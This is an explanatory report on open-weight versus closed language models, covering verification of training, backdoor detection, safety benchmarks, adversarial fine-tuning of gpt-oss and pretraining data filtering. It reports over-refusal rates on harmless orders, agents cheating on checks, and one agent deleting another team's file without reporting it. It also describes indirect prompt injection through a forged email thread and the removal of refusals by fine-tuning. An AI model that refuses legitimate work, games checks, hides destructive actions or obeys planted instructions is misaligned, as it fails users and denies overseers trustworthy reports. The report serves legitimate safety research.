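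Released weights matter most to malicious users, who can also fine-tune away a model's refusals. Attacks developed on open weights sometimes work on closed models too, so a release can make other companies' products less safe. Defenders benefit from the same research, and much of what they know about the weaknesses of closed models came from studying open ones. Zingg and colleagues think attackers gain more, because developers are slow to fix models and old copies remain in circulation. This argument is convincing for capabilities that could cause serious harm, but less so for weak models.

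Their conclusion that open data and weights do not "meaningfully help" people detect a poisoned model is too pessimistic. They also report that detectors using the weights have proved effective, although these often fail when the poisoning has no trigger. It would be fairer to say that open weights help, but unreliably.

Openness helps most when the developer is dishonest. Zingg and colleagues suggest strengthening this protection with a kind of lottery. A developer would publish a hash of its dataset, and a public source of random numbers would then determine which documents to use and in what order. A dishonest developer would have to plant more poisoned documents to be confident that enough were selected, which might make them easier to find. Users would still need proof that the developer had trained on the selected documents.

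If a developer has already decided to release its weights, releasing the data and code too seems to add only a modest security risk, since most of the attackers' advantage comes from the weights. Zingg and colleagues nevertheless suggest that releasing only the weights may be best for users who want to host and customise a model. Legal risk seems a stronger reason than security risk to withhold the rest, because copyright holders can use published data to prove that a developer used their work.

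### What outsiders can still check

Open source software is a high standard for judging models. A hospital has to choose among language models, and it can check a fully open one in more ways than a closed one. Customers of a closed model can only send it questions and study the answers, and the company may change the model after they have tested it. A hospital that downloads the weights can test the exact file it will use.

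Searching published training data for test questions, private records or pirated books gives stronger evidence when it finds them than when it doesn't. A developer has no reason to publish a test's answers as training data if it didn't train on them, but it may have left out a file that contained them.

The training pipeline consists mostly of ordinary code, so the many-eyes argument, that flaws are more likely to be found when more people can read the code, works well for it. People have uploaded models to Hugging Face with malicious code in the accompanying scripts, and reviewers can catch it by reading those scripts. Regulators can check whether a developer wrote code to filter out hazardous material, and investigators can trace a faulty dataset to whoever supplied it.

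Publication also creates a lasting record. If somebody invents a better backdoor detector in 2030, researchers can run it on data that a developer published in 2026. A former employee who knows that the published dataset is incomplete can point to a specific false claim. Zingg and colleagues doubt that openness deters much dishonesty while detection is so difficult, but a developer also has to worry about future detection.

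A closed developer can get some of these benefits by privately showing its data and code to a regulator. The regulator would have the same difficulty linking them to the weights. Zingg and colleagues warn that a government's approval could inspire unjustified trust if it is based on files the developer never used.

Openness also gives users some independence from their supplier. Anyone with suitable hardware can keep running a downloaded model after its maker closes down or withdraws access. Users of closed models lack this protection. US export controls, for example, temporarily cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But even with open models, people who can't train their own still depend on others for the next one.

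The Apertus team made its own case for full openness shortly before the ETH analysis appeared. Xu and colleagues write that readers can trace every claim in their report to released files, and that institutions unable to train a model from scratch can build on theirs. Some results support their case. Before the release, 15 organisations tested the weights for deployment and found problems the team had missed, including a faulty setting that led the larger model to make up the results of its tool calls. Researchers with access to the model's internals also found that a detector for false answers, which had worked on Llama, failed on Apertus because of abnormally large values in the model's deeper layers.

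But Apertus 1.5 also shows how hard it is to explain a model's behaviour from its data. The model sometimes claims that another company created it, especially in less common languages. The developers checked the data from the later stages of training and found nothing that taught it to say so. They suspect the cause is text generated by other models. Such text can pass on traits even with every obvious sign of its origin removed. The developers had all the data and still could not establish the cause of a fairly simple fault. An outsider would find it much harder to detect a fault that someone had deliberately hidden.

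Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they do not claim to understand the model's internal behaviour. They also withhold the criteria for their manual tests of weapons-related abilities, a sensible exception to full openness because the criteria could help malicious people. Readers have to take their word that the published recipes are the ones they ran.

Supporters of OLMo make a similar case. Lambda's *Open model, open metrics* invites readers to inspect the code, reproduce the run or adapt it. Lambda is a cloud company that worked with the Olmo team on Olmo Hybrid, and it rents out computing power, so it has an interest in people accepting the invitation. Donaghy and colleagues include OLMo and Apertus among the models whose recipes outsiders can follow but will not get exactly the same weights from. Reproducing the run therefore means making a similar model, which is useful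 for science but does not rule out tampering.

### Having the files and being able to use them

Apertus fits a pattern that Paris and Rismani (2025) describe in *When Openness Fails*. They draw on system safety, an engineering discipline that looks for the causes of accidents in interactions among machines, people and institutions, as well as in broken parts. They separate three meanings of openness: the properties of a release, such as its files and licences; the actions it allows people to take; and the effects people hope for, such as autonomy. A release can have the properties without enabling the actions, or enable the actions without producing the effects. In their example, a model's licence lets anyone modify it, but most people can't afford to fine-tune it.

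The data, code and permission needed to retrain the larger Apertus model are all available, but hardly anyone has the chips to repeat the run. Even if a national laboratory had them, and some future method let it reproduce exactly the same weights, it would confirm only that the developers told the truth about their training. It would not know whether a stranger had planted a backdoor in one of the web pages they used, so the public's trust might still be misplaced.

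A small research group may be able to search a model's training data even if it can't afford to run the model, let alone retrain it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision and full context length would take 12 H100 GPUs, at an upfront cost of about $300,000, not including servers. The Pile, a well-known training dataset, takes up 1,346 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

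Lack of money is one obstacle to research, and Solaiman and colleagues point out that thin documentation can be another. A simple interface makes access easier, but it also helps malicious people with few technical skills.

Paris and Rismani imagine an organisation that releases a model for a minority dialect, with its weights, code and data, so that the dialect's speakers can adapt it. The speakers may not know that "open source" means they may change the model. Technical discussions may never happen in their dialect, or local institutions may lack the staff to maintain the model after the first year. Paris and Rismani conclude that people should judge openness in light of the intended users and their circumstances, and keep reassessing it after the release.

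This is good advice for developers, but it is hard to turn into a ranking. A rise in chip prices would lower a model's openness without any change to its files, and two careful assessors could disagree about what a community can do. Paris and Rismani offer a hypothetical scenario but no scoring method.

The general public won't retrain a large model to verify it. The people who might are at a few companies, universities and public computing centres. For users to benefit, at least one of these groups would need enough computing power, independence from the developer, and a reason to spend money checking someone else's model instead of training its own.

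## Safety and reliability tests of open-weight and closed models

In several tests from 2026, open-weight models behaved worse on average than closed ones, though some of the same tests also found closed models that behaved very badly. Releasing a model's weights does not change its answers, so the difference must come from something else, such as the models' age, size, or safety training, or the filters that a hosted service adds.

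### A robot in a hospital room

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 language models in charge of a simulated robot that looks after patients. Each model received a description of a room containing three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment, along with a list of 11 actions the robot could take. A user then gave it a harmful order. The model could refuse or send the robot commands, which the software simulated.

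The 270 harmful orders covered categories such as drug theft, physical abuse and invasion of privacy. One reads, "The emergency alarm panel is sounding. Ignore it." OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded each response against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. A model's violation rate is the share of its responses that broke at least one principle.

The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models. Individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. Anthropic's Claude models averaged 13.5%, Google's Gemini models 28.0% and OpenAI's GPT models 36.9%. Among the open-weight families, Alibaba's Qwen averaged 63.4%, Google's Gemma 64.4% and Meta's Llama 80.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model and one of the oldest in the sample, had a rate of 93.3%, close to those of the worst open-weight models.

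GPT models wrote the orders, checked them and graded the responses, so the grading may be biased. But Claude did better than GPT, which suggests that the grading did not simply favour GPT models. Nakao and Takemoto also read 45 responses themselves and broadly agreed with the grades.

The researchers rewrote each harmful order as a harmless one and counted how often the models refused, because a robot that refused every order would have a violation rate close to zero but be useless. This is partly a test of reliability, since a reliable assistant carries out proper requests. The average refusal rate was 11.9%, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless orders and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%. A small open-weight Llama model had the highest rate, 57.0%.

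Across all 72 models, violation rates were unrelated to refusals of harmless orders. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, models that obeyed fewer harmful orders tended to refuse more harmless ones. Each family had only seven models, but the pattern is a reason to check both rates before choosing a model.

### Newer and larger models did better

Newer models had lower violation rates among both closed and open-weight models. Larger open-weight models also tended to have lower rates than smaller ones, but this relationship was weaker, and Llama models with 70 billion parameters still had high rates.

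Nakao and Takemoto estimated the effects of age and size together for 45 open-weight models. A model of average age and size had an expected violation rate of about 69%. Being newer by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the models typically differ, lowered the rate by 13 percentage points, and being larger by one standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale) lowered it by 10.5 points. A model that was both newer and larger by these amounts would have an expected rate of about 46%, still nearly twice the median for closed models.

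This calculation leaves out the closed models because their developers rarely publish model sizes. It can explain differences among open-weight models, but it can't show how much of the gap between open-weight and closed models comes from size.

Age alone could create such a gap. Suppose researchers test ten closed and ten open-weight models, and every model from 2024 complies with 60% of harmful requests while every model from 2026 complies with 20%, whether or not anyone can download it. If most of the closed models are from 2026 and most of the open-weight models are from 2024, the closed group will have a lower average compliance rate.

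| Invented example | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2024, each obeying 60% | 2 | 8 |
| Models from 2026, each obeying 20% | 8 | 2 |
| Average for the whole group | 28% | 52% |

Open-weight and closed models from the same year show no difference in scores. Across all years, the open-weight models average 24 points higher, where higher is worse. These results would not be evidence against releasing weights.

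In the robot study, model age explains some of the differences between models, but not the whole gap between open-weight and closed ones. Violation rates fell over time at a similar pace in both groups, and the closed models' trend line stayed below that of the open-weight models throughout.

### Other explanations for the gap

Size is a strong candidate for explaining the gap between open-weight and closed models. Google makes both the closed Gemini models and the open-weight Gemma models, and Gemma's average violation rate was more than twice Gemini's. Because both have the same developer, this difference can't simply come from careful companies keeping their weights private. But Gemma is small enough to run on modest hardware, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of openness and size either.

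The money and effort a developer puts into safety may matter more than either. All 26 closed models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three rich companies with large safety teams. The sample did not include xAI's Grok, which does badly in other safety tests. A different choice of closed models could have produced a smaller gap.

The open-weight group also effectively counts some models more than once, because it includes 14 models fine-tuned for medicine from versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. This fine-tuning made no consistent difference to safety, since seven of the 14 had lower violation rates than their general-purpose counterparts and seven did not. Many of these models therefore inherit the strengths and weaknesses of a model already in the sample. Llama and its descendants make up 17 of the 46 open-weight models, and all 17 had violation rates above 60%.

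Finally, Nakao and Takemoto reached the closed models through their developers' APIs but ran the open-weight models on their own computers. Any content filter in a hosted service would have improved the closed models' results. The comparison is fair for a hospital comparing products it could use as they come, but misleading for someone who wants to know whether the closed models' weights are safer, because the same weights might do worse without the filter.

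Whatever its cause, the gap matters to hospitals that run a model themselves to keep patient records private. Nakao and Takemoto point out that the models best suited to this did worst. Such a hospital would have to add its own protections, and the researchers tested only one. They added reminders to behave responsibly to the instructions for the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, which lowered the average rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminders, one small medical model, MedGemma 4B, refused 96.3% of harmless orders, up from 7.0%.

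### Agents under attack

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by sending emails or moving money. For *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 simulated versions of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack and attacked agents that were using them. In a direct attack, the user asks the agent to do something harmful. In an indirect attack, the user is honest, but someone else hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, an attacker plants a forged email thread in which the user seems to approve sharing confidential data, and the agent sends the data to the attacker.

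An agent using the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst against direct attacks, which succeeded 59.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents built on open models are better at following instructions than at recognising malicious ones, and that closed models resist direct misuse much better. But agents built with Google's development kit did worst against indirect attacks, which succeeded 55.7% of the time. More than a quarter of the attacks succeeded even against the most robust agent, Anthropic's Claude Code.

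These results are for whole agents, so the software around the model affects them too. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's kits often carried out a harmful action first and refused afterwards. Chen and colleagues think this happens because the software sends several commands at once, which leaves the model little chance to consider the consequences of each one. A developer could fix that fault without changing the model's weights. Researchers would need to run open-weight and closed models in the same software to find out how much the choice of model matters.

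### Closed models that cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents engage in what researchers call reward hacking, which means cheating on ordinary tasks by passing a check without doing the job properly. The test is relevant to reliability as well as safety because someone who relies on the agent may think the work is finished when it isn't.

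*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) tests 20 models in 25 scenarios each, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and never reported the deletion.

| Closed model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
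| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that open-weight models from Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, but that two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more than any of them. A customer who chose a closed model because closed models are safer on average could still get the model that cheated most. Knowing the developer isn't enough either, since the two Google models in the table are almost 55 points apart.

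TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that models often learn to cheat in training, when they are rewarded for passing a check. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating in cybersecurity exercises had tried it. In The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute also attributes much of the behaviour to the details of a model's training, and not just to its ability. This supports the idea that a developer's training choices matter more than whether it publishes the resulting model.

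The institute's figures also show why cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that four closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic each cheated in 9.1% to 14.1% of their 475 runs. These rates are higher than the best in Gray Swan's test, but the models were older and the tasks were different. The institute counted as cheating any action outside a task's limits that served as a shortcut to the goal.

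Closed models also vary widely in how well their safeguards resist people seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks, as *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports.

Open-weight models look weaker in Gray Swan's test of indirect attacks, which hide instructions in what an agent reads. At least one of 15 attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. For Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, the rate was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

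Such figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. If each of the 15 attacks had the same independent chance of success, an overall success rate of 94.3% would mean about 17% per attack. Nemotron would look much safer in a test that allowed one attack than in a test that allowed 15.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that people who host an open-weight model themselves want to know that it behaves reasonably by default. They have no hosted service to catch its mistakes. On that view, open-weight models need better built-in protections than closed models do, but these results suggest that many have worse ones.

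Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from fully checking the results. The company developed 12 of its 17 tests with Nvidia, although it says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the conclusions. Nvidia came last in the test of indirect attacks, so that result shows no sign of favouritism.

### Why access and behaviour need separate scores

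In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue that a single safety score hides too much. They reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, then gathered public evidence on four closed and six open-weight models. They scored each model on seven measures from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The table gives the average for each group.

| Measure | Four closed models | Six open-weight models |
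|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Resistance to one attack | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Resistance to 100 attacks | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Privacy | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Transparency | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Ease of auditing | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The study's composite safety score is the average of the last six rows, and it is about 0.16 higher for the closed models. More than half of that difference comes from the last two rows, which measure what developers disclose and what auditors can check. The composite alone could therefore exaggerate how much better the closed models behave.

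Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when the evidence is against them. It is the closest of these measures to factual reliability, since a sycophantic model will repeat its user's mistakes. The open-weight models were somewhat more sycophantic. Neither this measure nor the robot study covers hallucination, in which a model makes up facts without prompting from the user.

Open-weight and closed models score almost equally on resisting 100 attacks, and the two highest scores belong to open-weight models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. This evidence is weak. Ulurmak and Kurban describe 13 of the 70 values in their main table as estimates, but their table of sources labels 27 that way, including eight of the ten scores for resisting 100 attacks. The underlying tests also used different methods. They present the comparison as an illustration and do not claim that either group is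 inherently safer.

Their argument for keeping the measures apart doesn't depend on those numbers. Researchers can examine the weights of an open-weight model and try attacks that are impossible through an API, so they may find more faults in it even if it has no more than a closed model. Developers of closed models may publish internal tests that outsiders can't repeat.

Ulurmak and Kurban therefore recommend reporting capability, behaviour and disclosure separately. Averaging behaviour and disclosure into one score would obscure information that users and regulators need. A hospital that wants to know whether a robot will ignore an alarm needs the behaviour results, ideally for the exact version it plans to use. A regulator that wants to check the developer's claims also needs to know what the developer disclosed and what outsiders can inspect.

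### Nobody has compared the tiers

These studies all sort models into two groups, those with downloadable weights and those without. Models released with only their weights are therefore grouped with models whose data and code were also published, so the studies can't show whether safety rises or falls with each openness tier.

Fully open models are so rare that their behaviour would hardly affect the open-weight average. Suppose a study tested 40 models with only their weights released and two fully open ones, and the 40 obeyed 70% of harmful requests on average. The average for all 42 would be 69% if the fully open models obeyed 50%, and 71% if they obeyed 90%. These averages are almost the same, although full openness would look safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second.

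Neither Olmo nor Apertus, two of the best-known fully open models, appears in the robot study or in Ulurmak and Kurban's sample. The closest thing to evidence about a higher tier is Gray Swan's result for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which did worst against hidden instructions. It scores 83 out of 100 on Artificial Analysis's Openness Index, just below the fully open models. But one result isn't enough to establish a pattern, and the model would presumably have been just as easy to trick if Nvidia had kept its training data secret.

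Artificial Analysis also runs a Safety Index that tests open-weight and closed models on both harmful and legitimate requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. Researchers could now run a better study by comparing models' scores on its two indexes, matching models by age, size and ability. They could add factual questions with known answers to count how often models in each tier make things up. They should also test every model without outside filters, and then with the same filter on all of them, to separate what the weights do from what a hosted service adds.

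## OpenAI's gpt-oss and safety testing before weights are released

Most safety tests, including the simulated hospital robot and Gray Swan's attacks on agents, measure a model as its developer supplies it. This is reasonable for a closed model, because the developer controls the copy everyone uses. But anyone with the weights can leave out the content filter and train away the refusals, so before releasing an open-weight model, its developer has to judge how dangerous it would be after a skilled, hostile person altered it.

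A developer also cannot reverse a decision to release a model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August, it released the weights of gpt-oss, and people later downloaded the larger of the two models over 3 million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it could not have removed the copies people already had.

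Fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken its refusals by accident, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases the weights of its own models. One person's altered copy can spread to many others, they note, although altering the largest models still takes expensive hardware and expertise. They conclude that developers of open-weight models should act on weaker signs of danger than developers of closed models, who can catch some misuse through a hosted service.

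### OpenAI plays the attacker

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rulebook on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before the release whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

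*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it before releasing its weights. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, but those rates are of little use in judging a copy whose refusals someone has removed. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

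OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did about as well as before on general science questions. OpenAI then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. It taught the biology version to search the web and trained it on biology questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It trained the cybersecurity version on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the model had to solve by typing commands into a computer.

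The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The biology tests also included three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

### What the altered models could do

One biology result shows why testing only the released version isn't enough. On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the fine-tuning it scored higher than human experts.

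The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more tests, on which the altered model was about level with o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web access. The altered model was generally the strongest of the open-weight models.

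In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to combine many steps, every model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals made no difference. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set.

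OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. On the second question, OpenAI argued from marginal risk, finding that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public, and said the results contributed to the decision to release.

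### How strong the evidence was

The researchers compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with unaltered versions of other open-weight models because they had no capacity to fine-tune those models in the same way. An attacker could presumably have improved those models too, so the study probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

The evidence about the most gpt-oss can do is weaker, because here the errors would make the model look less capable than it is. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and the hacking exercises included no newly discovered flaws in real software. A better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model, and attackers' methods keep improving while the released weights stay the same. The study can therefore establish a minimum for gpt-oss's capabilities, but it can't rule out that someone will make the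 model more capable.

Wallace and colleagues also did not try training the model on documents like the hazardous biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. This is an obvious attack, and they list it as a possible source of further gains.

A series of releases can also each pass a marginal-risk test and together do great harm. Suppose ten companies, one after another, each release a model that scores 3 points higher than the best public one on a test of hazardous biology. Each company has added little, but the best public score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues make the same objection to relying on marginal risk alone, and say developers must also consider the absolute level of danger. OpenAI did so by using its High threshold, although it set that threshold itself and its own committee decided whether the model had crossed it.

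The study gave OpenAI reasonable grounds for this release, since the altered model was about as capable as a closed model below the High threshold, and some public models nearly matched it. The same method would give much weaker grounds for releasing a stronger model. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High, and that safe releases would then need new safeguards.

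### What other developers report

Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. Among organisations that had released language models in 2025, they took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face and chose each one's most downloaded model. They then read the models' technical reports for any mention of five kinds of safeguard.

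| Safeguard | What the developer does | Models whose reports mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Removes harmful material from training data, or selects data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Tampering evaluations | Tests the model after altering it as an attacker might | 1 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Trains the model so that later fine-tuning is less able to undo its safeguards | 0 of 10 |
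| Staged deployment | Widens access gradually before the full release | 0 of 10 |
| Model provenance | Makes copies and altered versions easier to trace | 0 of 10 |

Six reports mention data curation, those on Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron Nano, Granite 3.3 and Phi-4. Only IBM's Granite report gives it its own section, while the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 reports spend one to three sentences on it. Some of these passages describe safety work later in training rather than the filtering of pre-training data. Only gpt-oss has tampering evaluations. The reports on DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE Deep, LLaDA and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 mention none of the five.

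Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may have used a safeguard without writing about it. Their table measures disclosure, not the quality of safety work. But a hospital or regulator reading the reports couldn't tell a developer that skipped a safeguard from one that used it without reporting it.

Developers may say little about tamper-resistant training because it doesn't work very well yet. Researchers measure it by how much fine-tuning an attacker needs to restore an unwanted ability. They often count this in steps, each of which adjusts the weights using a small batch of text. Inventors of new defences often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps. Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make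 the attack too much trouble for most people.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reached a similar verdict in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, writing that methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models "remain immature". One such method is unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose a particular ability. They cite research in which attackers reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. They thought filtering the pre-training data looked more robust. The Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, also treats these risks as urgent, as Tse and colleagues note, but aims to preserve the benefits of open release.

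### Leaving hazardous text out of training

Refusal training and unlearning mostly teach a model not to use what it knows, so the knowledge stays in the weights, where an attacker can recover it. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning it at all. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of this idea. The researchers, mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied how much biology they filtered out.

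The filter had two stages. The first picked out every document containing at least two technical terms from a blocklist, which was 8.42% of the pre-training documents. In the second, a small language model classified each of those documents as dealing with either the hazardous subject or ordinary biology. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded everything the blocklist had picked out. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, even in the most compute-intensive version.

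To measure the effect, they used a public set of biology questions that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Models can often guess the answers from the wording. Guessing at random would score about 25%, but always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

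| Filtering | Hazardous subject, options shown | Hazardous subject, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Blocklist only | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Blocklist, with the second stage added late in training | 34% | 27% | 58% |
| Both stages throughout | 35% | 26% | 57% |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when the options were hidden, and their general ability did not suffer. They still beat chance when they could see the options, probably because some clues remained in the wording.

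The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the removed subject, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge either, but it quickly broke the safeguards added to the other models.

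This is a large improvement on several hundred steps, but it still isn't much protection, since the attacks took about 17 hours on two powerful chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be getting good data, because the question set and accompanying papers cost over $200,000 to produce. The papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so much of that money presumably paid for experts to choose papers and write questions.

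Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on paper abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, made them much worse at answering from the abstract. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. This weakness matters less if the attacker could read the same text without the model. However, experts usually search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues knew of no test of whether large models with expert knowledge also search better than those without it.

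Filtering seems to suit some dangers better than others. A model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, and those facts appear in a small share of documents. But a model can be abusive without special knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models resist tampering. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a filter would remove it for both. The team's experiments also used small models that were weaker than others of their size.

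### Newer experiments, and the filter in gpt-oss

For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed hazardous documents from the training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as they would have expected without the halving. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case in which filtering was ineffective, but the comparison mainly tests the halving. A model can probably still learn most of a subject from half the material on it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the material on the subject they targeted.

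Researchers have since tried to make filtering more precise and harder to undo. Undesired passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, so throwing out whole documents wastes good text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses this by filtering individual tokens.

In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi reported a way to strengthen filtering in *DETER*. While training a model on filtered text, they also repeatedly adjusted its weights to make it worse at the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the performance of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. The result is promising, but the model was small and medicine is a much broader subject than biological weapons.

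*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a less reassuring result for models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the larger models lost the most. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, although larger models needed more computing. An attacker who has the removed data can therefore undo most of the protection, so it matters whether the developer publishes that data.

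### Can a developer publish everything except the danger?

Class I of the Model Openness Framework, its highest class, requires a developer to release its training datasets and the code that prepared them. Documents filtered out before training are not training data. A developer could therefore apparently remove hazardous text, publish the rest of the corpus, and still reach Class I with no loss of safety.

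The first difficulty is that publishing a filtered corpus can reveal what was removed. Developers often start from a public collection of web text, as O'Brien and colleagues did, so anyone who has both the original and the filtered version can compare them and list the harmful documents that are missing.

How much this helps an attacker depends on the filter. Suppose a public collection has 100 million documents, of which 10,000, or 1 in 10,000, are hazardous. A filter as broad as the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* would remove 8.42 million documents. If it caught all the hazardous ones, 1 in 842 of the removed documents would be hazardous. The most lenient filter in that study removed only 0.94% of documents. If a filter that selective still caught every hazardous document, the attacker would have 940,000 documents to read, and 1 in 94 would be hazardous. A more precise filter is better for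 the model because it removes less harmless text, but it also makes the hazardous documents easier to find for anyone who recovers what was removed.

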